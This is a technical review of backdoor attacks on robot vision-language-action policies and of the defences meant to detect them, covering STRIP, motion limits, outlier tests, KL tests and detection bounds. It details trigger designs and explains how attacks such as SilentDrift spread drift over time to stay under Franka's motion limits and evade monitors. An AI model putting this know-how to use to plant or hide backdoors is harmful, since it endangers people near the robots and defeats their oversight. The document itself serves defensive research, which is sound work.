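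When An and colleagues shrank the upside-down cup to 1% of its usual size, the robot failed in 21% of runs, down from at least 95% at half size or larger. So the attack depends on the cup being clearly visible, but a filter that obscured a full-sized cup that much would probably obscure the bowl too.

A more selective defence could blank out everything unrelated to the instruction. It would have to decide what is unrelated, and objects the instruction doesn't mention can still matter, such as an open drawer that the arm must pass over to "put the bowl on the plate". *TrustVLA*, which repaints small suspicious regions, does not guarantee recovery when the trigger is inseparable from the task's objects.

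The closest measurement for a scene trigger is INFUSE's test with the blue mug. Zhou, Wei and colleagues think the mug trigger survived because the model relies on robust features of the object and not on fine image detail. That explanation is plausible and should also apply to an upside-down cup. But the mug triggers the backdoor by being present, whereas FlowHijack's cup triggers it only when upside down. Compression might blur the difference between the cup's rim and its base before it hides the cup. The claim that triggers based on an object's state survive filtering therefore rests on reasoning and on a statement that An and colleagues make without giving figures.

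### The case for filtering anyway

Compressing an image or adding noise to it takes one quick operation and requires no access to the model's internals or knowledge of the trigger. In most of the LIBERO tests, these filters lowered the robot's normal success rate by only a few percentage points.

Input filters can work against fragile triggers. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) applied 15 kinds of image corruption to backdoored image classifiers. The backdoors held up well under some corruptions and broke easily under others. A user who doesn't know the trigger can't tell in advance which corruption to choose, but an attacker who relies on a delicate pixel pattern risks the user choosing one that disables it.

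Images from real cameras vary more than simulated ones, which may make triggers less reliable. *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested BadVLA on a real arm with five tasks and five models. The robot failed in 54% to 76% of triggered runs, far fewer than in *BadVLA*'s simulations. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to changes in lighting, viewpoint and background. They had little reason to get the best out of BadVLA because they were promoting a rival attack, but their explanation is plausible. Filters might do more against a trigger that the model already barely recognises than they did in the tests on BadVLA and INFUSE, which ran in LIBERO, where the trigger looks much the same every time.

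### STRIP: does the output stay the same?

A defender can disturb the image and watch how the model reacts, instead of trying to destroy the trigger. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test of this kind for image classifiers. It blends the incoming image with several others and runs the classifier on each blend.

STRIP exploits the fact that the attacker wants a trigger that works on any image. In its main example, a classifier reads handwritten digits, and a small square in the corner makes it output "7" whatever the digit is. Blending a normal 8 with a 5, a 3 or a 0 produces varying answers, but if the 8 carries the square, the answer is always 7.

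The test measures the classifier's uncertainty by entropy. If the classifier gives class $i$ the probability $y_i$, the entropy of one blend is

$$H = -\sum_i y_i \log_2 y_i$$

and STRIP averages this over all the blends. Suppose there are two classes and two blends. For a clean image, the classifier gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 on one blend, which has an entropy of 1, and 0.75 and 0.25 on the other, which has an entropy of 0.81. The average is 0.91. For a triggered image, it gives 0.99 and 0.01 on both, and the average is 0.08. With a threshold of 0.3, STRIP flags only the triggered image.

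The defender can set the threshold from clean images alone. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, clean images had a mean entropy of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30 with one of the triggers. If entropy is normally distributed, a 1% false-alarm rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30 = 0.27. Gao and colleagues used 0.28 and missed none of 2,000 triggered images. With the digits and the square, they missed 1.85% at the same false-alarm rate. Triggers that work only on certain kinds of image can evade the test.

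### What breaks when the output is a movement

A flow-matching policy has no classes, so it has no class probabilities. A defender could instead measure how much the predicted movements vary across the disturbed images and treat low variation as suspicious. This test would suit a backdoor that always produces the same movement, but *TMT* points out that a backdoored robot policy's output can change from step to step.

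FlowHijack's small-offset attack shows the problem. Suppose that, for four disturbed versions of a normal image, the policy plans to move the hand 2.0, 2.4, 1.8 and 2.2 centimetres. The standard deviation is 0.22 centimetres. If the trigger adds one centimetre each time, the movements become 3.0, 3.4, 2.8 and 3.2 centimetres, and the standard deviation is still 0.22. In general, adding a constant to every value leaves the spread unchanged:

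$$\operatorname{Var}(A + c) = \operatorname{Var}(A)$$

A test that measures how much the outputs vary can't detect the offset as long as the offset survives the disturbance. The fixed-pose version would be easier to catch because its output should barely change with the image. An and colleagues tested neither version against STRIP.

Normal spread also changes during a task. An arm crossing empty space has many acceptable paths, so small changes in the image may change its plan a lot. It has little room to vary when lowering a peg into a hole. If the normal spread is one centimetre in the first phase and one millimetre in the second, a spread of three millimetres is suspiciously small in the first and unusually large in the second. A single threshold can't handle both, and a defender who sets one for each phase must know which phase the robot is in.

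A flow-matching policy starts each action chunk from fresh random noise, so its output can vary even when the image stays the same. A perturbation test would have to reuse the starting noise for every version of the image, or first measure how much of the variation comes from that noise.

A token-based policy such as the original OpenVLA produces a probability distribution for each of its seven action numbers, so a defender can compute the entropy. But low entropy may just mean that the next movement is obvious, as when the gripper should stay closed around a bowl.

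### TeCo: do different corruptions agree?

Liu and colleagues' test, TeCo, needs only the classifier's final answer. It applies each of the 15 corruptions at five levels of severity and records the lowest level at which the answer changes, or 6 if it never does. The score is the standard deviation of these levels. A high score is suspicious because a trigger tends to resist some corruptions much better than others.

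With three corruptions, a clean image might change class at levels 3, 3 and 4, which gives a score of 0.47. A triggered image might change at level 1 under blurring, at level 5 under compression, and never under noise, which counts as level 6. Its score is 2.16.

Almost any corruption slightly alters a continuous output such as a movement, so the defender has to choose a tolerance for what counts as a changed answer. A tolerance of one millimetre may register a change at the first level for every corruption, and one of five centimetres may register no change at all. In both cases the score is zero, whether or not there is a trigger. Comparing tokens doesn't solve this, because a trivial shift can change the token. If a movement can range over ten centimetres, each of OpenVLA's 256 bins is 0.4 millimetres wide.

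*TMT* adapts both tests to robot policies and reports limited success on tasks not used to set them up.

Speed is also a problem. Gao and colleagues needed 6.1 milliseconds to check ten blends with a small classifier, on top of 4.6 milliseconds for the classification itself. The original OpenVLA takes 0.33 seconds per step, so ten extra runs in sequence would add more than three seconds to every step. TeCo can require 75 extra runs, which would add about 25 seconds. Doing the runs in parallel would reduce the delay but require more hardware.

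### Triggers in the robot's joints

The trigger in Guo and colleagues' State Backdoor is the position of the arm's joints at the start of a task, with no object or mark added to the scene. They imagine a maintenance technician leaving the arm in a slightly unusual pose. On a real six-joint arm, the backdoored π0 completed 96.3% of pick-and-place runs from the normal starting position and failed 96.1% of runs from the trigger position.

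They tested three defences:

- Fine-pruning removed up to 10% of the network, and the attack success rate stayed above 90%.
- Compressing the images to 50% quality left it at 86%, while normal success fell considerably.
- Semantic Shield, a defence used during training that steers the model's visual attention towards meaningful parts of the image, lowered it from 90.0% to 89.7% on average.

Guo and colleagues conclude that image defences can't affect a trigger outside the image. This is clearly right for joint angles that a policy receives as numbers, because image filters don't process them. But the cameras may also see the arm, and a model could learn to recognise the unusual pose by sight. The original OpenVLA doesn't take joint angles as input, yet the attack on OpenVLA succeeded 92% to 95% of the time on the real arm. Either Guo and colleagues added that input or the model recognised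 the pose in the images. The compression test doesn't show which, because a pose, like a mug, can remain visible in a heavily compressed picture.

None of the three defences checks the joint angles. Before each task, a user could compare the six angles with the usual starting position, or return the arm to it. Guo and colleagues chose trigger poses that look natural to a person, but joint sensors can register differences that a person would miss. Whether the check works would depend on how much the starting position normally varies and whether the sensor readings are correct.

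## SilentDrift: smooth errors against limits on speed, acceleration and jerk

A defender who can't remove the trigger from the input can still monitor the arm. The simplest form of trajectory anomaly detection is a motion filter, which compares the robot's speed, acceleration and jerk with fixed limits. In *SilentDrift*, Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that they argue can pass such a filter by pushing the hand off course gradually. Simple arithmetic with the limits of a real arm supports their claim.

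### What a motion filter checks

Let $x_t$ be the hand's position at step $t$ and $\Delta t$ the time between steps. The filter calculates

$$v_t = \frac{x_t - x_{t-1}}{\Delta t}, \qquad a_t = \frac{v_t - v_{t-1}}{\Delta t}, \qquad j_t = \frac{a_t - a_{t-1}}{\Delta t}$$

and stops the arm if the speed, acceleration or jerk is too high. Franka Robotics builds limits of this kind into its arms. Besides limiting speed, it limits acceleration to 13 m/s² for the Panda and 9 for the Research 3, and jerk to 6,500 and 4,500 m/s³.

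Suppose a hand at rest jumps 5 cm in one step and stops again. At 50 steps per second, its speed is 2.5 m/s, which only the Research 3 allows. The acceleration is 125 m/s², roughly ten times either arm's limit, and the jerk peaks at 12,500 m/s³. At 20 steps per second, the speed falls to 1 m/s, but the acceleration, 20 m/s², is still too high for both arms.

A sudden gripper release is a jump in the gripper's opening, which Franka's limits on the hand's motion don't cover, so those limits would not stop an attack like DropVLA. If the fingers open by 4 cm in one 0.02-second step, they move at 2 m/s. A filter with a low limit on finger speed would react to that, but it would also react to every normal release.

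LIBERO doesn't enforce a real arm's limits either. It runs on the simulation software robosuite, whose example settings let a single command move the arm by up to 5 cm in each direction. An attack that works in LIBERO may therefore include jumps that a real arm would not execute.

### One millimetre at a time

The policies that Xu, Shang and colleagues attacked output changes in the hand's position, so the robot adds each movement to the last. If the attack adds an error $\delta_t$ to each movement in a chunk of $K$ steps, the hand ends up off course by

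$$E_K = \sum_{t=0}^{K-1} \delta_t$$

An error of 1 mm per step adds up to 5 cm over 50 steps. The hand drifts at 2 cm/s if the robot takes 20 steps per second, and at 50 steps per second it drifts at 5 cm/s, about 3% of the Panda's speed limit. If the hand is already moving forward at 20 cm/s, a sideways drift of 5 cm/s raises its total speed to only 20.6 cm/s.

The following table compares three ways to move the hand 5 cm off course at 50 steps per second. The values are for the added movement alone. On a real arm, the controller fills in positions between the policy's steps, which would lower the peaks.

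| Added movement | Peak speed (m/s) | Peak acceleration (m/s²) | Peak jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm in one step | 2.5 | 125 | 12,500 |
| 1 mm per step for 50 steps | 0.05 | 2.5 | 125 |
| Smooth ramp from 0 to 2 mm per step, over 50 steps | 0.1 | 5 | 250 |
| Panda limit | 1.7 | 13 | 6,500 |
| Research 3 limit | 3.0 | 9 | 4,500 |

The steady error starts abruptly but stays far below every limit. The ramp's acceleration and jerk peak at its end, when the added movement stops. An attack can therefore pass Franka's limits without being smooth, as long as it is spread out over time. A user could lower the limits, but a speed limit of 5 cm/s would make an ordinary 30 cm reach take six seconds.

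Most robots take fewer than 50 steps before using a new image. Black and colleagues had π0 replan from a new image after 16 steps on robots running at 20 steps per second, and after 25 steps on those running at 50 steps per second. *FlashVLA* (2026) describes π0.5 as also replanning after executing the first 16 of its 50 planned actions. If the error grew by 1 mm per step, the hand would be 1.6 to 2.5 cm off course by the time a new image affected the plan.

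### Results in LIBERO

The trigger is a small red dot in the camera image that appears as the hand nears its target. The hand then drifts away and the task fails. Xu, Shang and colleagues tested the attack on π0 and on VLA-Adapter, a policy with half a billion parameters:

| Policy and measure (%) | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter, clean model's success | 99.8 | 98.4 | 96.2 | 91.8 | 96.6 |
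| VLA-Adapter, backdoored, no trigger | 99.8 | 97.4 | 95.2 | 88.8 | 95.3 |
| VLA-Adapter, attack success | 95.6 | 97.1 | 88.7 | 91.4 | 93.2 |
| π0, clean model's success | 96.2 | 97.8 | 94.6 | 84.2 | 93.2 |
| π0, backdoored, no trigger | 95.8 | 97.0 | 93.2 | 83.6 | 92.4 |
| π0, attack success | 95.4 | 96.9 | 88.2 | 90.1 | 92.7 |

Xu, Shang and colleagues score the attack as *TrustVLA* does, by the share of normal success that the trigger takes away. Both robots still completed their task in 6% to 7% of triggered runs. The score doesn't measure how far the hand drifted, because it counts every failure the trigger causes equally.

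The results may not carry over to other policies. Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, tried to reproduce the attack on a smaller flow-matching policy and got 0% attack success.

### The effect of chunk length

Xu, Shang and colleagues also varied the chunk length. The values for eight steps match those for VLA-Adapter on LIBERO-Spatial, so the test probably used that setting. The last column follows from the other two:

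| Steps per chunk | Success without trigger (%) | Attack success (%) | Success with trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.4 | 56.1 | 41 |
| 4 | 99.2 | 82.5 | 17 |
| 8 | 99.8 | 95.6 | 4 |
| 16 | 98.6 | 96.2 | 4 |

The attack works better with longer chunks, as expected if errors build up between the robot's observations. Beyond eight steps, longer chunks add little because nearly every triggered run already fails. Error build-up would also explain why attack success was 18.2% when the trigger appeared only 5 cm from the target, since the hand probably had too little time to drift.

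The robot with one-step chunks took a new image before every movement, and it still failed 59% of its triggered runs, compared with 7.6% without the trigger. Looking at every step therefore often fails to correct the error, although Xu, Shang and colleagues write that it lets the model do so at once. A backdoored policy that still sees the trigger in the new image can plan another wrong movement. Their proof that errors add up also assumes that the rest of the planned motion stays the same, which is true within a chunk but not after a new image.

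### The evidence that nobody would notice

The claim of stealth rests on mathematical and visual evidence. Mathematically, the added movement follows a smooth curve. For the visual evidence, Xu, Shang and colleagues show a normal and a triggered run side by side as a series of images, and plot the hand's path in each. The two paths separate only in the final approach.

An appendix describes a detection protocol in which people review replays and sensors monitor the motion, and it concludes that SilentDrift gets past both. It does not report the sensors' limits, the detection and false-alarm rates or the number of reviewers, so the claim that the attack evades motion detectors is unsupported, as is the same claim about FlowHijack. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* nevertheless repeats as fact that the drift bypasses physics-based detectors.

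SilentDrift succeeds about as often without smoothing. In a comparison that again seems to use VLA-Adapter on LIBERO-Spatial, the attack success rate was 96.6% with a constant error per step and 95.6% with the smooth version. Smoothness would help mainly against a detector with much tighter thresholds than Franka's, for instance thresholds learned from normal runs.

### A possible jump when the attack ends

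The published equations suggest that the drift isn't smooth at its end. The added movement follows a curve $S$ over the attack window, the series of steps in which the attack is active. If $s$ runs from 0 at the start of the window to 1 at its end, then

$$S(0)=0, \quad S(1)=1, \quad S'(0)=S'(1)=0, \quad S''(0)=S''(1)=0$$

Xu, Shang and colleagues add the curve $S$ to the actions, and each action is a change in position. $S$ therefore describes the added speed, and its slope describes the added acceleration. The added speed is at its maximum when the window closes and drops to zero one step later. They conclude that the added velocity and acceleration are zero at both ends, which would be correct if $S$ described how far the hand is from its normal path.

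In the table's example, the ramp is adding 2 mm per step when the window ends, and then it adds nothing. At 50 steps per second, the added speed drops from 10 cm/s to zero in 0.02 seconds, an acceleration of 5 m/s². This is about 27 times the highest acceleration during the ramp, which is about 0.19 m/s². The stop is still within Franka's limits, but a detector that compares the motion with normal runs might flag it.

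Nobody has measured whether this jump occurs in the robot's motion. The equations describe the movement the attacker wants the policy to imitate, but the trained policy may smooth out the stop or keep drifting while the trigger is in view. There is also no jump if the run ends before the window does.

The size of the jump in the LIBERO experiments is also unclear. The paper gives the drift in metres, but at that many metres per step, the hand would be more than a metre off course within ten steps, which is further than a Panda arm can reach. The number is probably in the simulator's scaled units, in which a full command is 5 cm. At 20 steps per second, the stop would then require an acceleration of about 6 m/s², again below both of Franka's limits.

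Normal motion can also jump. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), a review of robot learning, explains that a new chunk doesn't have to match the one the robot is still executing, so the motion can jump where they meet. A detector would have to distinguish these jumps from the one at the end of an attack. Some robots soften them by averaging the overlapping predictions of successive chunks, which would probably soften the attacker's jump too. Averaging wouldn't remove the drift, because if four overlapping predictions each contain an error of about 1 mm, so does their average.

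### Looking more often

A user can make the robot look more often without retraining it. *PACE* (2026), a method for choosing how much of each chunk to execute, treats this length as a choice made while the robot runs. The cost depends on how long the model takes to respond. If the robot waits for each new chunk, *vla.cpp* (2026), a study of software for running VLA models, gives the number of actions per second as approximately

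$$f \approx \frac{S}{L + S\,\Delta t}$$

where $S$ is now the number of actions executed per chunk and $L$ is the waiting time. On a real arm that executed 25 actions at a time, with 0.05 seconds between them, the measured rate fell from 17.7 to 5.0 actions per second as the waiting time rose from 0.11 to 3.65 seconds. By the formula, with the shortest wait, executing four actions per chunk would give about 13 actions per second, and executing one would give about six.

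A robot can avoid the pauses by computing the next chunk while it carries out the current one. But *Neuro Inspired Robotics* puts one run of a VLA model at 50 to 300 milliseconds, or 2.5 to 15 steps at 50 steps per second, so such a robot still can't base every step on a new image. Replanning at every step can also make the motors chatter, according to *Coupling Execution Horizon and Sampling Depth in Flow-Matching VLA Policies* (2026). Carrying out fewer steps of each chunk means more transitions between chunks, as *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) points out, and these would give an attacker more places to hide a jump.

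Looking more often only near an object would add less overhead than doing so throughout the task. Xu, Shang and colleagues propose this defence only as a concept. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) introduces a method that already behaves this way for other reasons. It executes more of each chunk when the arm moves freely and less when the arm grasps or places something. Looking more often can also improve normal performance. *PACE*, which uses slow points in the planned motion to choose where to stop, raised task success on real robots from 50.7% with full chunks to 70.4%.

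Both methods rely on information from the policy, though, and neither was designed to resist an attacker. *VLA Knows Its Limits* uses the model's attention weights, which a backdoor might alter, and PACE uses the planned speeds, which a gentle drift hardly changes. SilentDrift still worked more than half the time with one-step chunks, so observing more often can reduce the damage but is unlikely to stop the attack.

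### Checking the hand's position before a grasp

A drift too slow for a motion filter to detect still leaves the gripper in the wrong place. A separate system could compare the gripper's position with the object's just before the gripper closes. This would measure the accumulated 5 cm of drift directly, however smoothly the gripper moved.

Researchers have built such checks to catch ordinary mistakes. *CARE* (2026) uses one model to outline the gripper and the object in the image and another to estimate depth, then tests whether their 3D positions fit a grasp. It runs the check only at critical moments, such as when the gripper closes or releases an object, which limits computation. Checking before a release matters because SilentDrift can also make the robot miss when putting an object down.

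*Robot-Aligned 3D Gaussian Splatting for Precise Reaching with Wrist-Camera VLA Policies* (2026) instead trains a network to detect whether the hand has reached the right area, using the wrist camera, the instruction and the robot's state. Because it uses the instruction, such a check might also catch an attack like GoBA, in which the hand moves precisely to the wrong object.

*ContactGuard* (2026) checks the planned chunk before the robot touches anything. A model trained separately from the policy predicts the outcome of the planned movements, and the system can veto a grasp that is likely to fail. In four real grasping setups, it did better than monitors that judge only the current state. The predicted risk changed substantially when the image stayed the same and only the planned movement changed, so the monitor does respond to the plan. The planned chunk is the right place to look for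 a drift hidden inside it, but the tests involved ordinary failures and no backdoors.

These checks need extra models, cameras with a clear view and time to run. They also have to be accurate to a centimetre or two, because a robot that looks again after 16 steps may be only 1.6 cm off course. Such a strict limit is difficult when the robot can hold a bowl anywhere on its rim, as with FlowHijack's end-point filter. Xu, Shang and colleagues expect the threshold to be the hardest part to get right. Training a monitor to find it would take recordings of near misses as well as failures, and these are expensive to collect.

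## Outlier tests and distribution tests on predicted actions

A limit loose enough for every task will miss a drift of one millimetre per step. A defender can instead learn which actions a policy usually predicts in normal runs and compare new predictions with those. In November 2026, Syeda and Elmahallawy published a comparison of several such tests, which gave different results on the same attacks. On data from a real arm, one test flagged almost nothing while two others flagged the attacks every time.

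### The policy, the data and the attacks

The study mainly used SmolVLA, a flow-matching policy with 450 million parameters that outputs actions in chunks of 50 steps. The data were recordings of the SO-100, a low-cost arm with six joints, doing two tasks: sorting cubes, and picking up a brick and placing it in a box. Syeda and Elmahallawy ran the policy on 100 recorded camera frames per task, so it did not move an arm. They also filmed a real arm, but they scripted its movements by hand.

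They reproduced four published attacks and added three whose backdoors respond only to a combination of inputs:

- Cross-Modal Trigger needs an unusual reading of the joint angles and a noise pattern in the image.
- Self-Suppressing Trigger needs the joint reading and a keyword in the instruction. A second keyword switches the attack off.
- Multi-Trigger needs the joint reading, the noise pattern and the keyword, and the second keyword again switches it off.

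A defender who finds two of Multi-Trigger's three parts learns little by testing them, because no incomplete combination produced the attacker's action. The keyword is easier to defend against because it is an artificial tag. Ordinary paraphrases of it never set off Self-Suppressing Trigger, so a user who rejects instructions with odd tags would probably block both attacks.

### Isolation Forest

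Isolation Forest looks for data points that are easy to separate from the rest. As *RIFT* (2026) describes it, the method builds many random trees. Each tree picks one of the numbers that describe a point, splits the data at a random value between that number's minimum and maximum, and repeats until every point is alone or the tree reaches a maximum depth.

Take the values 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 5.0. The first cut lands somewhere between 1.0 and 5.0, and with a probability of 3.7/4.0, or about 93%, it separates 5.0 from all the others. The value 1.1 needs at least two cuts, one on each side. If $h(x)$ is the number of cuts that isolate point $x$, the score is

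$$s(x) = 2^{-\mathbb{E}[h(x)]/c(n)}$$

where $\mathbb{E}[h(x)]$ is the average over all trees and $c(n)$ is a typical number of cuts for a sample of $n$ points, about 8.4 for 100 points. A point that takes four cuts on average scores 0.72, and one that takes ten scores 0.44. High scores are suspicious.

Syeda and Elmahallawy fitted 100 trees to normal predictions from the backdoored model, using only the first step of each chunk. They set the threshold to flag about 10% of normal predictions. A detector that flagged predictions at random at that rate would also flag about 10% of triggered ones, so 10% is the baseline for the results. A 10% false alarm rate is also far too high for an alarm that checks every chunk. If errors were independent, 88% of normal 20-chunk runs would set it off.

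### The distribution test and the repetition test

The action-distribution-shift test compares groups of predictions instead of single ones. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much a distribution $Q$ differs from a distribution $P$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\ln\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

The KL divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. With the natural logarithm, its unit is the nat. The test computes it for each joint, from 100 predictions with the trigger and 100 without, and flags an attack if the average exceeds 1 nat.

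This test and Isolation Forest can disagree for a good reason. Suppose a joint's predicted angles normally follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, and the trigger narrows it to 1 degree around the same mean. For two bell curves,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \ln\frac{\sigma_P}{\sigma_Q} + \frac{\sigma_Q^2 + (\mu_Q-\mu_P)^2}{2\sigma_P^2} - \frac12$$

which here is 2.30 + 0.005 − 0.5, or about 1.81 nats. The distribution test would flag this attack. Isolation Forest would not, because each triggered angle lies in the middle of the normal range. The direction of the comparison also matters: with $P$ and $Q$ swapped, the same example gives 47 nats. Syeda and Elmahallawy don't state which direction they used, so the size of their values is hard to interpret.

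The repetition test runs the same triggered input twice and flags the attack if more than 30% of the second predictions match the attacker's intended action. A defender would need both a triggered input and knowledge of the intended action. Anyone with both has already found the backdoor, so the test mostly confirms that the backdoor works.

### Results on the SO-100 data

The last column is for STRIP, which here flags an attack if predictions on disturbed images vary less than half as much with the trigger as without it.

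| Attack and task | Attack success (%) | Isolation Forest (% flagged) | Mean KL (nats) | Second-run match (%) | STRIP ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Backdoor, sorting | 86 | 98 | 109.9 | 80 | 0.93 |
| State Backdoor, pick and place | 74 | 96 | 61.4 | 79 | 16.45 |
| BadVLA, sorting | 38 | 98 | 123.2 | 41 | 1.24 |
| BadVLA, pick and place | 82 | 99 | 103.6 | 80 | 0.11 |
| SilentDrift, sorting | 0 | 0 | 54.3 | 0 | – |
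| SilentDrift, pick and place | 0 | 8 | 32.2 | 0 | – |
| Cross-Modal, sorting | 79 | 11 | 4.6 | 0 | 7.42 |
| Cross-Modal, pick and place | 43 | 76 | 33.4 | 54 | 8.08 |
| Self-Suppressing, sorting | 67 | 1 | 143.7 | 73 | 3.53 |
| Self-Suppressing, pick and place | 66 | 9 | 109.1 | 66 | 4.96 |
| Multi-Trigger, sorting | 71 | 3 | 143.5 | 67 | 1.36 |
| Multi-Trigger, pick and place | 63 | 18 | 100 | 67 | 4.96 |

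Isolation Forest flagged 96% to 98% of predictions under State Backdoor, but only 1% to 18% under Self-Suppressing Trigger and Multi-Trigger, which is close to its false-alarm rate. The distribution test and the repetition test flagged both of those attacks on both tasks.

State Backdoor, designed by Guo and colleagues, was probably easy to catch because it reverses the sign of every number in the robot's normal action. If a joint's target angle normally lies between 80 and 100 degrees, the reversed angle lies between −100 and −80, far from anything in the normal data.

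STRIP flagged only BadVLA, and only on one task. With the three new attacks, predictions varied more with the trigger than without it, the opposite of the pattern STRIP is designed to detect. This would happen if predictions jumped between the normal action and the attacker's. A defender could also treat unusually high variation as suspicious, but nobody has measured how many false alarms that would cause.

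### Was the backdoor active when Isolation Forest ran?

The low Isolation Forest figures may not describe active attacks. With Self-Suppressing Trigger active on the sorting task, none of the policy's predictions came within 1.5 standard deviations of the normal prediction. Yet in the results that include the 1% figure, the average distance between triggered and normal predictions is 1.42. An average can't be lower than every value it averages, so the two distances must use different scales or come from different inputs.

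Cross-Modal Trigger's results are similarly odd. Isolation Forest flagged 11% on the sorting task, where an incomplete trigger never activated the backdoor, and 76% on the other task, where an incomplete trigger activated it in 46% of tests. The repetition test also found no matches on the sorting task, although the full trigger worked 79% of the time.

Some tests may have run on inputs with an incomplete trigger or with the keyword that switches the attack off, which would explain all of this. If so, the 1% to 18% figures would show only that a backdoored policy looks normal while its backdoor is inactive. The bell-curve example shows that an outlier test can miss an active attack, but these figures are weak evidence that this happened here.

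### SilentDrift's low scores

SilentDrift's backdoor did not work in this replication, so Isolation Forest's 0% and 8% don't show that the attack evades outlier tests. A working backdoor might still pass this test, because Isolation Forest received only the first step of each chunk, and SilentDrift adds almost nothing at the start of an attack.

The distribution test nevertheless flagged SilentDrift on both tasks, with KL divergences of 54.3 and 32.2 nats. It detected a change in the predictions even though the backdoor did not work. Perhaps the visual trigger shifted the predictions slightly, and a small shift can produce a large KL divergence if predictions normally vary little. Adding a harmless mug to the scene might do the same. Syeda and Elmahallawy report no false-alarm rate for this test.

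### Conflicting statements about LIBERO

Syeda and Elmahallawy also tested their three attacks on the original OpenVLA with LIBERO data. The attacks were less effective there, producing the attacker's action in 24% to 55% of tests. Isolation Forest flagged 10% of predictions on every LIBERO set for Self-Suppressing Trigger, 7% to 15% for Multi-Trigger, and 8% to 42% for Cross-Modal Trigger.

The paper contradicts itself about the other tests:

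- The introduction states that the attacks evaded all three defences, meaning STRIP, the repetition test and the distribution test.
- The results section puts the mean KL divergence at 0.04 to 0.12 nats, well below the threshold, so the attacks evaded the distribution test. The repetition test flagged Self-Suppressing Trigger and Multi-Trigger on every set except LIBERO-Long.
- The limitations section first repeats that the attacks evaded the distribution test on LIBERO, then adds in the same sentence that this test detects them "on most LIBERO suites".

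The results table supports the second account. It lists two of the three defences as evaded in most cases, which would be impossible if the distribution test and the repetition test had both flagged the attacks. The phrase "most LIBERO suites" does fit the repetition test, so the limitations section may name the wrong test. The claim about all three defences holds only for Self-Suppressing Trigger and Multi-Trigger on LIBERO-Long. Those attacks worked in only 28% and 24% of tests, so they could hardly have exceeded the repetition test's 30% threshold.

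### Why the distribution test is not an alarm

The distribution test flagged every attack on the SO-100 data, but it can't be used as it stands to stop a robot. The researchers knew which 100 predictions were triggered, while a robot in use produces one chunk of actions at a time, with no label showing whether it was triggered.

A defender could compare the latest 100 chunks with a reference from normal runs. If the robot executes 16 steps of each chunk at 20 steps per second, collecting them takes 80 seconds. A new task would also change the distribution, even without a backdoor. Rare triggers, meanwhile, barely change it. If 1% of the predictions in a log come from triggered scenes, the whole log's KL divergence from normal operation is at most 1% of the value for triggered predictions alone. In the bell-curve example, it falls from 1.81 nats to at most 0.018.

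A high value in the researchers' test is still informative. It shows that the predicted actions contain a difference that some detector might use.

### A limit on every detector

The KL divergence also limits what any detector can achieve, however sophisticated. Let $P$ be the distribution of whatever the detector observes in normal operation, and $Q$ the distribution when the trigger is present. The detector raises an alarm for some set $A$ of observations. Its false-alarm rate is $P(A)$, its detection rate is $Q(A)$, and

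$$Q(A) - P(A) \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)}$$

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the same event. An alarm is an event, so the first inequality follows from the definition. The second is Pinsker's inequality. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic, 2022) uses the first inequality to define when an attack on a camera-guided machine is stealthy. *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (Patil, Morgenstein and colleagues, 2025) uses the combined limit.

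If the KL divergence is 0.02, the detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most √(0.02/2) = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate therefore catches at most 11% of triggered cases.

Khazraei and colleagues cite a standard result that no calculation on the data can increase the KL divergence. If a detector receives only the hand's path, computing the hand's speed and jerk or passing the path through a neural network can't raise the limit.

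No detector can beat the limit, and real ones usually do worse because the best possible test compares how likely an observation is under $Q$ and under $P$, and a defender without triggered examples doesn't know $Q$. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) points out that Pinsker's inequality rules nothing out once the KL divergence reaches 2, and gives another bound, $\sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$, which is 0.93 at that point.

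For the LIBERO data, if one of the seven action numbers had a KL divergence of 0.12, the detection rate of a detector using only that number could exceed its false-alarm rate by at most 24 percentage points. Isolation Forest exceeded its false-alarm rate by about 32 points in one case, flagging 42% of Cross-Modal Trigger's predictions on LIBERO-Spatial. The 24-point limit doesn't apply there because Isolation Forest uses all seven numbers together, and combinations of numbers can differ more than each number alone.

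### Adding up evidence over many chunks

Weak evidence can accumulate. If chunks are independent, their KL divergences add up, so 50 chunks with 0.02 nats each contain 1 nat.

Suppose the hand's sideways position at the end of a chunk normally varies with a standard deviation of 5 mm, and a backdoor shifts it by 1 mm. For bell curves, the KL divergence is (1/5)²/2 = 0.02. The table compares the general limit with the best test for this case, which averages the positions and requires knowing the direction of the shift. Both columns assume that 1% of normal sequences cause a false alarm.

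| Chunks observed | Total KL (nats) | General limit on detection | Best test in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 11% | 1.7% |
| 50 | 1 | 72% | 18% |
| 100 | 2 | 94% | 37% |
| 400 | 8 | almost 100% | 95% |

A shift that is almost undetectable in one chunk is easy to detect after 400 chunks, if it lasts that long. But SilentDrift's trigger appears as the hand nears its target, so the attack may end after one or two chunks.

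An alarm also has to run continuously, without knowing when an attack might start. A common method, CUSUM, keeps a running total of the evidence for an attack and never lets it fall below zero, so that a long normal period can't hide a later change. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) gives the shortest average delay that any such method can achieve when false alarms are rare:

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln\gamma}{\mathrm{KL}}$$

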